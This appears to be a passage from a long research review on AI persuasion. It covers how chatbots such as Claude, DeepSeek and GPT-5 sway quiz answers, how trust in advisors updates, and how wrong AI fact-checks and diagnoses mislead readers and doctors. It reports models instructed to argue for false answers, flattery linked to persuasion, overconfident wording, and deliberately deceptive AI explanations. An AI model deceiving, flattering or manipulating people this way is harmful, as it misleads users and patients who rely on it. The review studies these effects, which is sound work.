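| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders, both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. When it argued for the wrong answer, people's accuracy was only slightly better than chance.

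The DeepSeek results come from a second experiment with 559 people, which replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. Half of the conspiracy claims were true, such as that the CIA had tested LSD on unwitting citizens. DeepSeek raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 when it argued for the wrong one. The second experiment had no human persuaders, so comparisons between DeepSeek and humans use the persuaders from the first experiment and are less reliable.

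Talking to Claude also made people more confident without making them more accurate. On the first quiz, people working alone were 66.5% confident in their answers on average, while those paired with Claude were 78.9% confident. But Claude argued for the right answer only about half the time, so its partners were right about 69% of the time overall, slightly less than the 70.2% for people working alone.

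### Which effect was larger?

In the table, Claude lowered accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong answer and raised it by 12.2 when it argued for the right one. This difference doesn't necessarily show that false arguments are more persuasive, because they had more room to change accuracy. People working alone already got 70.2% of the answers right, which left only 29.8% for true arguments to correct. Liu and colleagues mention this imbalance as a possible reason for the larger effects of false arguments.

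One way to adjust for it is to divide each change by the share of answers that could have changed in that direction:

true arguments: (82.4 − 70.2) / 29.8 = 12.2 / 29.8 ≈ 41%

false arguments: (70.2 − 55.1) / 70.2 = 15.1 / 70.2 ≈ 22%

On this measure, Claude shifted about 41% of the answers that could improve and about 22% of those that could get worse, so it was clearly more persuasive for true claims than for false ones. The corresponding figures are 34% and 23% for DeepSeek, and 26% and 11% for human persuaders.

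These percentages are net flows. The quiz takers did not answer before they chatted, so nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds. Some people may have rejected a true argument and moved to the wrong answer, perhaps because they suspected a trick. If *a* is the share of would-be wrong answers that a true argument put right, and *b* is the share of would-be right answers that it spoiled, then

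12.2 = 29.8 × *a* − 70.2 × *b*.

If *b* is zero, *a* is 41%. If *b* is 2%, *a* has to be about 46% to produce the same net gain. The true shares of people who followed the argument are therefore at least 41% and 22%.

The hidden movements probably don't reverse this conclusion. For false arguments to have won 41% of the answers open to them, they would also have had to push about 46% of the people who would otherwise have been wrong toward the right answer, the opposite of what Claude argued. Some distrust of this kind is plausible, since the quiz takers knew that the advice might be bad, but nearly half seems far too much.

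Another reasonable measure is the odds of a right answer, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. People working alone gave about 2.4 right answers for every wrong one. True arguments from Claude roughly doubled these odds, to about 4.7, and false arguments roughly halved them, to about 1.2, so the two effects were nearly equal. True arguments from DeepSeek multiplied the odds by about 1.7 and false ones divided them by about 2.2, so its false arguments had the larger effect.

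The comparison also depends on which questions are included. Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same conversations, leaving out 12 questions that more than 90% of people working alone had answered correctly. True arguments could hardly raise accuracy on those questions. On the remaining questions, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by 15.3 points and its false arguments lowered it by 10.9, so true arguments had the larger effect, the reverse of the original result.

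| Comparison for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +12.2 points | −15.1 points | Wrong answer |
| Change in accuracy without the 12 easiest questions | +15.3 points | −10.9 points | Right answer |
| Share of open answers won (net) | 41% | 22% | Right answer |
| Change in the odds of a right answer | × 2.0 | ÷ 1.9 | Nearly equal |

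The forecasting questions add another complication because nobody knew the right answers at the time. The researchers gave the persuaders the trend of the previous two weeks and treated it as the answer. That trend was right for 14 of the 18 forecasts, so someone who always followed Claude's "true" arguments would have got the other four wrong.

Without the forecasts, Claude's true arguments raised accuracy by about 14 points, to 94%, and its false arguments lowered it by about 19, to 60%. People working alone must therefore have scored about 80%. On that estimate, true arguments corrected about 70% of the answers that would have been wrong, while false arguments spoiled about 24% of those that would have been right. True arguments also had the larger effect on the odds of a correct answer, roughly quadrupling them, while false ones divided them by less than three. In percentage points, however,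 false arguments had the larger effect, by a wider margin than with the forecasts included.

A simpler measure is how often people gave the answer that the persuader argued for, which Liu and colleagues call compliance. Compliance with Claude was 88.6% when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, which looks like a large advantage for true claims.

But compliance includes people who would have given the persuader's answer anyway. Because people knew many of the answers, a persuader with no influence would have had compliance of about 70% when it argued for right answers and about 30% when it argued for wrong ones. That gap of about 40 points is close to the observed gap of 43, so almost all of the apparent advantage could reflect what people already knew. (The figures don't match accuracy exactly because the researchers scored compliance on forecasts by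 the trend rather than by what happened.)

The acceptance rate in a pushback evaluation is the share of corrections after which the user adopts the model's position. If the tester did not record what users believed beforehand, this rate could also overstate persuasiveness, because a model that told people things they already accepted would look highly persuasive.

Adjusting for how far belief could move doesn't always favor truth, either. In Costello and colleagues' Study 1, belief started near 55, leaving about 45 points to rise and 55 to fall. The rise of 13.6 points was about 30% of the available room, and the fall of 12.1 was about 22%. If the same adjustment produces a truth advantage in the quiz, the experiments may differ in more than their scales.

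### When does truth help?

The experiments differ in how much people already knew. Costello and colleagues' participants each picked a theory they felt unsure about, and false arguments moved them about as much as true ones. Many of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers already knew the answers, and false arguments left most of those answers unchanged. People may resist false arguments mainly when they know enough to check what the model tells them. Consistent with this, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only among people who were already very confident in their answers.

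Some false answers in the quiz were also unusually easy to resist, such as the claim that Lassie Armstrong was the first person on the moon. A model is unlikely to make that error unintentionally. Its unintentional errors are more likely to involve an obscure date or a dose, where the wrong answer looks much like the right one and the user has less to compare it with. The truth advantage in the quiz may therefore overstate how well protected people are in ordinary use.

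Whether truth has an advantage also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A test of whether people can tell good arguments from bad ones should adjust for the answers they would have given anyway. But researchers who want to measure how much damage a chatbot does should count the answers it changes, and if people are mostly right to begin with, a false argument has more answers it could change than a true one.

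The quiz figures allow a rough calculation. If Claude argued for the right answer in a share *q* of cases, it would change people's accuracy by

12.2 × *q* − 15.1 × (1 − *q*) points.

This is positive when *q* is above about 55%, so Claude would have helped these quiz takers on average even if it had been wrong on two questions in five. But the calculation assumes that its errors are spread evenly across questions. The break-even point would be different if a model were usually wrong about things its users knew well, or usually right about things they already had right.

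### Words of extreme certainty

Readers in a chat who can't check the evidence may rely on how sure the model sounds. Liu and colleagues looked for this in the transcripts by counting hedges, such as "maybe" and "probably", and maximizers, which are words for the top end of a scale. Their eight maximizers included "absolutely", "completely" and "totally".

Claude used more maximizers and fewer hedges than human persuaders did. Human persuaders who used hedges were not noticeably less persuasive, but each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with about 10 points more compliance. Claude used about 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than humans did, which corresponds to about 1.5 points, or roughly a fifth of its overall advantage of nearly 8 points.

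Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders. Longer messages were associated with slightly more compliance, but when the researchers considered all the features together, only the link through maximizers remained statistically significant.

This is suggestive at best, because the researchers did not experimentally change how certain the messages sounded. Maximizers may accompany some other feature that people find convincing. DeepSeek used them even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall, so they cannot be the whole explanation.

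Still, a chatbot's certainty would be a poor guide to truth. A model can write that Darwin "absolutely" sailed on the *Endeavour* as easily as that he sailed on the *Beagle*. People risk embarrassment if they sound certain and turn out to be wrong, so listeners have some reason to take their certainty seriously. A chatbot doesn't run that risk within a single conversation, and if people respond to its certainty as they would to a person's, they will give its false claims credit that the evidence doesn't justify.

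### Ten questions with the same partner

Claude's persuasiveness declined over the quiz, mainly for false arguments. It started about 13 points above human persuaders in compliance and lost about one point with each further question. Compliance with its false arguments fell by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points between the first question and the tenth, while compliance with its true arguments did not fall significantly. DeepSeek showed a similar pattern, and human persuaders showed no decline for true or false arguments.

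The two models repeated their rhetorical habits more than people did, but if quiz takers had grown tired of that style, their compliance with true arguments should have fallen as well. Liu and colleagues found a more specific sign of distrust. When people stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one, their overall compliance dropped from 72.6% before that argument to 60.5% afterwards. People who resisted a false argument from a human partner showed no comparable drop.

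About nine in ten people paired with Claude correctly guessed that their partner was an AI, but that alone probably does not explain the decline. About half of the people with human partners also thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance with false arguments did not fall significantly during the quiz. The quiz takers received no answers until the end, so those who became more skeptical of Claude must have done so by comparing its arguments with what they already knew.

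## Do people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them?

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people followed Claude's false arguments less often as the questions went on. If users generally learn to ignore a chatbot that is often wrong, its mistaken corrections should do less damage over time. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving advisors different track records and comparing how many people still followed them.

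Each participant answered the 30 questions, such as which way a helium balloon moves inside an accelerating car, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the advisor defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant regardless of its record, so how often participants accepted its answer there shows how much the record mattered. The advisor was instructed to give its wrong answers.

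### The same record, with and without the answers

In Experiment 1, 123 students at one American university talked with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The instructions warned them that the advisor might sometimes be wrong. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer. Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 128 students but left out this feedback. The table gives the acceptance rates for the last question.

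| Advisor's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half of the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Students who got feedback did learn to distrust an advisor that was always wrong. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded 56% in the first conversation and only 35% in the fourth. But it persuaded 61% on the last question, probably because students were only 21% confident of their answers, compared with 91% for the first four questions. They had just seen the advisor be wrong four times in a row, and they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. People can evidently distrust an advisor and still follow it when they don't know the answer.

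Without feedback, students found an advisor that had been wrong every time as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Their trust was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected students to start out wary and to gain trust in a good advisor.

### How fast should trust fall?

Following an advisor after four straight errors sounds foolish, but whether it is depends on how much a person trusted it beforehand. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use a standard formula for this. Suppose a person expects an AI to be right with probability *p*, and holds that expectation as firmly as if it came from *S* earlier trials. After *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones, the person should expect it to be right with probability

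(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

Someone who initially expects the AI to be right 80% of the time, and gives that expectation the weight of 10 trials, should still expect it to be right 57% of the time after four errors (8/14). With a weight of only two trials, the figure drops to 27%. Regular chatbot users may have a large *S*, since their expectations rest on many earlier answers. On a question with two options, a person who has no idea of the answer does better to follow an advisor that is right 57% of the time than to guess.

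Real people adjust more slowly than they should according to the formula. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people complete 30 trials with a simulated AI, in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each trial, people learned whether the AI had been right and stated how accurate they expected it to be. Their expectations moved in the right direction, but at about half the formula's rate. In the example above, that would leave a person at roughly 69% instead of 57%.

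The average combines two very different reactions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that 67.3% of the stated expectations did not change at all after feedback, while the rest moved by nearly the recommended amount. People whose ratings stayed the same may still have learned something, since they may have rounded off a small change.

### Why did a bad record go unused?

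Without feedback, a person can only estimate *c* and *f*, for example by comparing the advisor's claims with what they already know. Earlier research on human advice found that people could do this. In one study, people estimated the years of historical events and learned which advisors were good without ever seeing the correct answers. But a wildly wrong year is much easier to recognize as a mistake than a wrong choice between two options. A model can also give an explanation that makes an implausible answer seem reasonable.

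The experiment's design removed most of the remaining evidence. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student was confident in all four answers but right on exactly two. The always-right and always-wrong advisors therefore each agreed with the student twice and contradicted them twice. Students who judged each advisor against their own answers would have given both the same score.

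People's confidence is usually a better guide than it was in the experiment, where they were right about only 50% of the things they felt sure of. At that rate, on two-option questions, an always-right advisor and an always-wrong one would contradict them equally often. If they were right 90% of the time, the first would contradict them on 10% of those questions and the second on 90%, a difference that would be hard to miss. The result may therefore understate how well people can spot a chatbot that is always wrong on a subject they know. Liu and colleagues' quiz fits this explanation, since people working alone got about 70% of the questions right, and participants did grow warier without feedback.

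Even so, the students in Experiment 2 resisted many of the always-wrong advisor's false arguments. When the advisor disagreed with them in the first four conversations, the always-right one persuaded them 83% of the time and the always-wrong one only 53%. Yet on the last question, they trusted the always-wrong advisor as much as ever. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

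*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a study of how people use AI recommendations, supports the same conclusion. When participants were almost certain of an answer and barely changed it after the AI contradicted them, they changed their estimates on the next task 10.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% in other cases. But the gap shrank to 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance, when the analysis accounted for differences between participants, rounds and recommendations. Most of the raw gap probably arose because some people rarely change their estimates, not because people had learned to distrust the AI.

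### Talking people out of what they know

In Experiments 1 and 2, the last question was one the student was unsure about. Experiment 3 comes closer to a mistaken correction, because its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned the 420 students to receive feedback or not, and to have conversations or see only hints, which were single messages that named the supposedly correct answer without giving reasons.

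Conversations persuaded 42% of students to give up their correct answer, and hints persuaded 17%. Only about 3% would have switched by chance.

| Advisor's record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, without feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong advisor did slightly better than the always-right one, though the difference could be due to chance. With feedback, the always-wrong advisor's success rate fell to 21%, which was not clearly above the chance rate.

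Overall, however, feedback did not reduce how often students accepted mistaken corrections. In conversations, it lowered acceptance from 48% to 21% for the always-wrong advisor but raised it from 38% to 67% for the always-right one. Averaged over the two, acceptance was 44% with feedback and 43% without. Students learned from feedback which advisor to trust, and that advisor could then mislead them more easily. Similarly, in Experiment 1, when an advisor that had always been right argued for a false answer on the last question, 96% of the 24 students accepted it.

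The chatbots people use every day are right far more often than wrong, so for an occasional mistaken correction, the 67% may be more relevant than the 21%.

### Is knowing the answer a defense?

In these experiments, whether the advisor was more persuasive when defending the truth depended on how sure people already were. On the first question, students were confident and the advisor had no record yet. When it disagreed with them in Experiments 1 and 2, it persuaded 84% of them when it defended a true answer and 57% when it defended a false one. On the last question, where students were unsure, true answers had no such advantage. In Experiment 1, the advisor persuaded students 76% of the time with true answers and 82% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

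The gap on first questions was much smaller in Experiment 3, so Jones and colleagues pooled the relevant model conversations from all four experiments. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident.

Nearly all of this came from people who were right. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the estimated chance that a false argument would persuade them fell from 82% to 60%. For people who were wrong, the same rise lowered the estimated chance that a true argument would persuade them only from 83% to 77%. People who are confident and right often have better reasons to set against the argument than people who are confident and wrong.

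People seem to need a conversation to tell the chatbot's true answers from its false ones. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, without feedback, hints with no discussion were no more persuasive when true (25%) than when false (32%). So the true answers were not simply more plausible, and something in the discussion must have exposed the weakness of the false ones.

Students who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability gave more right answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were somewhat harder to persuade. A score one standard deviation higher on that scale went with an acceptance rate about 4 percentage points lower.

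Knowing the answer therefore helps protect people from being misled, but only in a few cases. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong, so about 12% of all initial answers were both right and confident. The questions were deliberately tricky, so the share would be higher for everyday facts, but people tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

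The defense may also be weaker against sincere errors. On these questions, the model would have given the true answer without instructions, and it may argue better for its own answer. When a model makes a sincere error, its own answer is the false one. The instructed models also abandoned their position in 8% of conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. Leaving out these concessions weakened the overall truth advantage, although it strengthened the link with confidence.

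Evidence from human advisors suggests that a true answer can still be easier to defend, even for someone who didn't originally know it. In Experiment 4, people who had to defend a true answer succeeded about equally often whether they had originally got the question right (55%) or wrong (57%).

### People as advisors

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The 386 participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37. Some played the advisor, and all the others received feedback. The advisor was either always right or right half the time.

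Across all conversations, people ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's 65%. On the last question, a perfect record raised the model's success rate from 55% to 90%. For human advisors, the rate rose from 45% to 51%, which could be chance.

Poor explanations may be why human advisors got so little credit for being right. When they defended a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, including one that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". GPT-5 did so in about 5%. It didn't need to say anything false in those conversations, so its false statements are the closest thing in the experiments to sincere errors. Nearly half of them came from one question, which asked whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if both were the same size. GPT-5 made Everest almost four times too tall on the shrunken Earth.

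Having a true answer to defend helped human advisors more clearly than it helped GPT-5. Human advisors won 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. GPT-5 won 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Human advisors did worst, at 26%, when they had to defend a false answer they had rejected themselves, perhaps because they find it hard to argue for something they don't believe. Across true and false answers combined, human advisors abandoned their position in about 6% of conversations, while GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

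But people don't always follow AI advice more than human advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants judged models more trustworthy and convincing than human advisors, but donated about the same amount whether a model, a person or nobody advised them. Those models recommended almost the same donations as people did and tended to accommodate the user's view, whereas GPT-5 had instructions to win.

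### Flattery, mistakes and lies

Jones and colleagues also used a newer model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery, such as a compliment on the participant's reasoning, was the tactic most consistently linked with success. When the advisor's first message contained flattery, the odds of persuading someone who disagreed were about 2.5 times as high, even after the researchers accounted for how the participant had opened the conversation.

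The experiment did not assign flattery at random, so flattery may not have caused the difference. The researchers had also told the models to build rapport, which probably encouraged them to flatter. Flattery can't be essential to persuasion, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Still, a reply can flatter a user and wrongly correct them at the same time.

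Participants in Experiment 1 could not tell accidental errors from instructed ones, whatever the advisor's record. In Experiment 3, students who received no feedback rated the always-wrong advisor as more deceptive than the always-right one after talking to it, but they followed its advice at least as often.

What a person should do after a chatbot misleads them depends on why it did so. They can still rely on it for other subjects if it is merely bad at probability, but if it has instructions to mislead, a good answer on another subject is little reassurance. Jones and colleagues worry that people will treat a system that is working against them as one that makes honest mistakes.

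### Would higher stakes or more practice help?

Participants had five short conversations about puzzles in one sitting, with no extra pay for being right, and the researchers measured their beliefs immediately afterwards. The finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from students at one university, because everyone who took advice in Experiment 4 received feedback. People with more to lose might check more carefully, and people who use the same chatbot for months might learn its weaknesses.

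Payment and feedback together help people reject a chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers and let them consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others. In an experiment with 450 people, some received a bonus for each correct answer and immediate feedback. Those who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer rejected that answer 42% of the time with the bonus and feedback, and 20% of the time without these.

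They also followed the right answers slightly more often (92%, up from 88%), so they had not become more suspicious of everything. This is better than the trade-off in Jones and colleagues' Experiment 3, where feedback mainly moved trust from one advisor to another. Perhaps the bonus made people check the answers themselves. The same people received both the bonus and the feedback, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Even with both, people followed most of the wrong answers they received.

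*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested the effect of payment using questions that a model nearly always got wrong. The questions covered small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and people could decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, people consulted a live model that made genuine errors. They declined only 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without AI. A replication with stored wrong answers had similar results.

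Later experiments paid 10 cents for a right answer and took away 10 cents for a wrong one. In one of them, which reminded people of the stakes before every question, payment reduced how often they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, still well below the 27% of people who had the same stakes and no AI. Because the stakes were small, these experiments can't rule out a larger effect when a mistake is expensive. But they suggest that Jones and colleagues' results didn't occur just because the students were unpaid and didn't care.

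More practice should help most when people can learn something from each outcome. *Learning to Trust* (2026) studied people who saw an AI's stated confidence and then learned whether it was right. When the AI was more accurate than its stated confidence suggested, a model of their learning found that their general trust changed much more after right answers than after wrong ones. Chatbot users rarely get such clear feedback. They may never learn whether a claim about history was true, and a failed job application doesn't show which piece of advice was bad.

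Experience with one kind of task also affects trust in another. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, people who finished a task with 10 points more trust in the AI started the next one with 3 to 4 points more, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone who has seen a chatbot reliably fix their grammar may therefore trust it somewhat too much when it corrects them about history.

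## What happens when an AI fact-check, diagnosis or lesson is wrong?

Nearly all the false arguments in the persuasion experiments came from models that researchers had told to mislead. Studies of fact-checking, medicine and teaching offer more evidence on unintended errors, because some used mistakes the model made on its own. In others, researchers planted the errors, so it matters which kind of error each study used.

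### Fact-checks that call true news false

An early version of ChatGPT, running on the now long-outdated GPT-3.5, was good at spotting false news but bad at recognizing true news. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) had it check 40 real political headlines, half of them true, without telling it to mislead.

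| | ChatGPT said "true" | ChatGPT was unsure | ChatGPT said "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines but confirmed only three of the true ones. The 90% alone doesn't show that it could tell true from false, because a checker that called every headline false would have caught all the false ones. When unsure, ChatGPT often said it had no information about whether the event had happened, which is better than denying news that its training data could not contain.

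Four of ChatGPT's 22 "false" verdicts (18%) were wrong. In ordinary use, that share would depend on how much of the news is false. If 900 of 1,000 headlines were true and ChatGPT made errors at the same rates, it would label 180 true headlines and 90 false ones as false, so two thirds of its "false" verdicts would be wrong.

The researchers then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some people saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's under every headline, some could click to reveal ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people. One set of participants said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

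Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT mislabeled as false was 12.75 percentage points lower among people who saw all of its verdicts than among people who saw no fact-checks (95% confidence interval 6.89 to 18.67). Belief in the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about was 9.12 points higher, perhaps because people took its failure to refute them as a partial endorsement.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. The two harmful effects would account for most of it:

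(4/20) × 12.75 + (2/20) × 9.12 ≈ 3.5 points.

Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, almost entirely by increasing belief in true headlines. People already doubted much of the false news, so they mainly needed help recognizing true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely gave. When it did confirm a true headline, people were 11 points more willing to share it. When people could choose whether to see the verdicts, they looked at slightly more than half, and their discernment hardly changed.

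Current chatbots would probably mislabel far fewer true headlines than GPT-3.5 did. Most of the chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' news test were right over 90% of the time, but the test had no human readers, so it didn't measure how people react to the remaining errors. Those errors could be more persuasive than GPT-3.5's, since Jones and colleagues found that an advisor could more easily mislead people who had learned of its good record.

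### A wrong label with a reason attached

ChatGPT gave reasons for its verdicts, so the headline experiment can't separate the effect of the word "false" from the effect of the argument. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested the two separately. Its 589 participants made 11,780 judgments of news headlines. They rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, such as "This is false", while others also saw an explanation.

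The researchers made the wrong explanations deceptive on purpose. They gave GPT-3, an older model than the one behind ChatGPT, a true headline and had it complete the sentence "This is FALSE because...". For false headlines, they had it explain why the headline was true. They checked the facts and logic of the results and ended up with 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. They also favored text that was relevant and not repetitive, so participants saw GPT-3's better output.

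| | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True headline labeled false | −1.72 points | −0.72 points |
| False headline labeled true | +0.71 points | +0.32 points |

Everyone received a label for every headline, so these figures seem to compare wrong labels with right ones rather than with no label. In both rows, adding an explanation increased the label's effect by about two fifths, so most of the damage came from the label itself.

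Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. People probably had less to revise when the verdict was right, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz, so this doesn't show that lies are inherently more persuasive.

Faulty logic in the AI's explanations protected people somewhat from believing false headlines, but not from doubting true ones. An explanation is logically invalid if it could be entirely true and the verdict still wouldn't follow, as in this invented example: "The senator did not vote for the bill, because she has served three terms." When the AI called a false headline true, people believed it 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid. When the AI called a true headline false, invalid explanations were not significantly less effective than valid ones, and the estimate was in the opposite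 direction. The claim in the paper's abstract that invalid explanations are less credible and weaken the deception therefore holds only for the false headlines.

People who scored well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also not significantly harder to mislead. Neither were people who said they knew the topic, and this group was slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations.

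### Doctors who already had the right diagnosis

A doctor usually has more information to check a wrong explanation against than someone reading a headline does. To count mistaken corrections in medicine, researchers have to record the doctor's diagnosis before the AI gives its own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw the answers of an AI assistant called CORA and could change their own. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, searched medical texts and cited the passages it used. Its errors were unintended.

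The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones, so on average they were much better off with CORA. But in 48 cases the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these (35%) the doctor gave up the right answer. (The other six spoiled answers came when CORA had agreed with the doctor's original answer.)

Almost all of the 17 cases in which doctors abandoned the right answer involved a citation that seemed to support CORA. Before making their final choice, the doctors judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. They abandoned the right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one passage did, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

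The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the difference. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already partly convinced by the answer may have been more likely to see support for it. The numbers are also small. Still, passages that discuss the right disease without establishing the answer are easy to mistake for evidence, and a real medical text is harder to dismiss than a claim the model makes without a source.

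The doctors also had good reason to pay attention to citations. When most of the physicians who reviewed a question found at least one supporting citation, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they found none. A doctor who trusted well-supported answers would usually have been right, and would have been misled mainly when a wrong answer had a convincing source.

### How the explanation is laid out

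In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI or with GPT-4's output in one of three formats. The researchers left GPT-4's errors in place.

| What the radiologists saw | Wrong diagnoses in 20 cases | How often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
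|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5 | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 7 | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right as well as its diagnosis, and for the ranked list, only the first diagnosis counts.)

Step-by-step reasoning didn't make GPT-4's wrong diagnoses noticeably more persuasive than diagnoses with almost no explanation, whereas the deceptive headline explanations did make wrong labels more persuasive. The difference may be that a radiologist can check each step against the scan, while most people who read a headline have nothing to check it against. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI.

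The results for the ranked lists are harder to interpret. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop considering others. But GPT-4 got different numbers of cases wrong in different formats, and the additional cases it got wrong in the lists may have had especially tempting wrong answers. The radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis beforehand, so some who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis may have reached it on their own.

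That can happen often. In Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation but showed its suggestions in only some of them, chosen at random. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 56% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 39% of the time if it was hidden. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.)

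The visible suggestions seem to have added about 17 points, though the study was small and the difference could be due to chance.

### Do training and seniority protect doctors?

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included training in critically evaluating AI output. Half could consult unmodified recommendations from GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

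Doctors offered unmodified ChatGPT advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those offered flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If accuracy in the other three was unaffected, it must have been about 29 percentage points lower in the cases with errors. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may have been even larger, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

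The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it can't rule out that the course helped somewhat. The doctors also didn't commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so nobody can count how many gave up a correct one.

Experience helps more clearly, though how much it helps varies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The system was simulated. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to earn the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions did not come from a language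 model, so they gave the radiologists no argument to examine.

In a study of skin diagnosis, experienced doctors did much better than lay people when the AI was wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, who saw an AI diagnosis with different kinds of explanation. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department, explanations from a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, and medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. It is unclear from the article whether the researchers planted the AI's errors.

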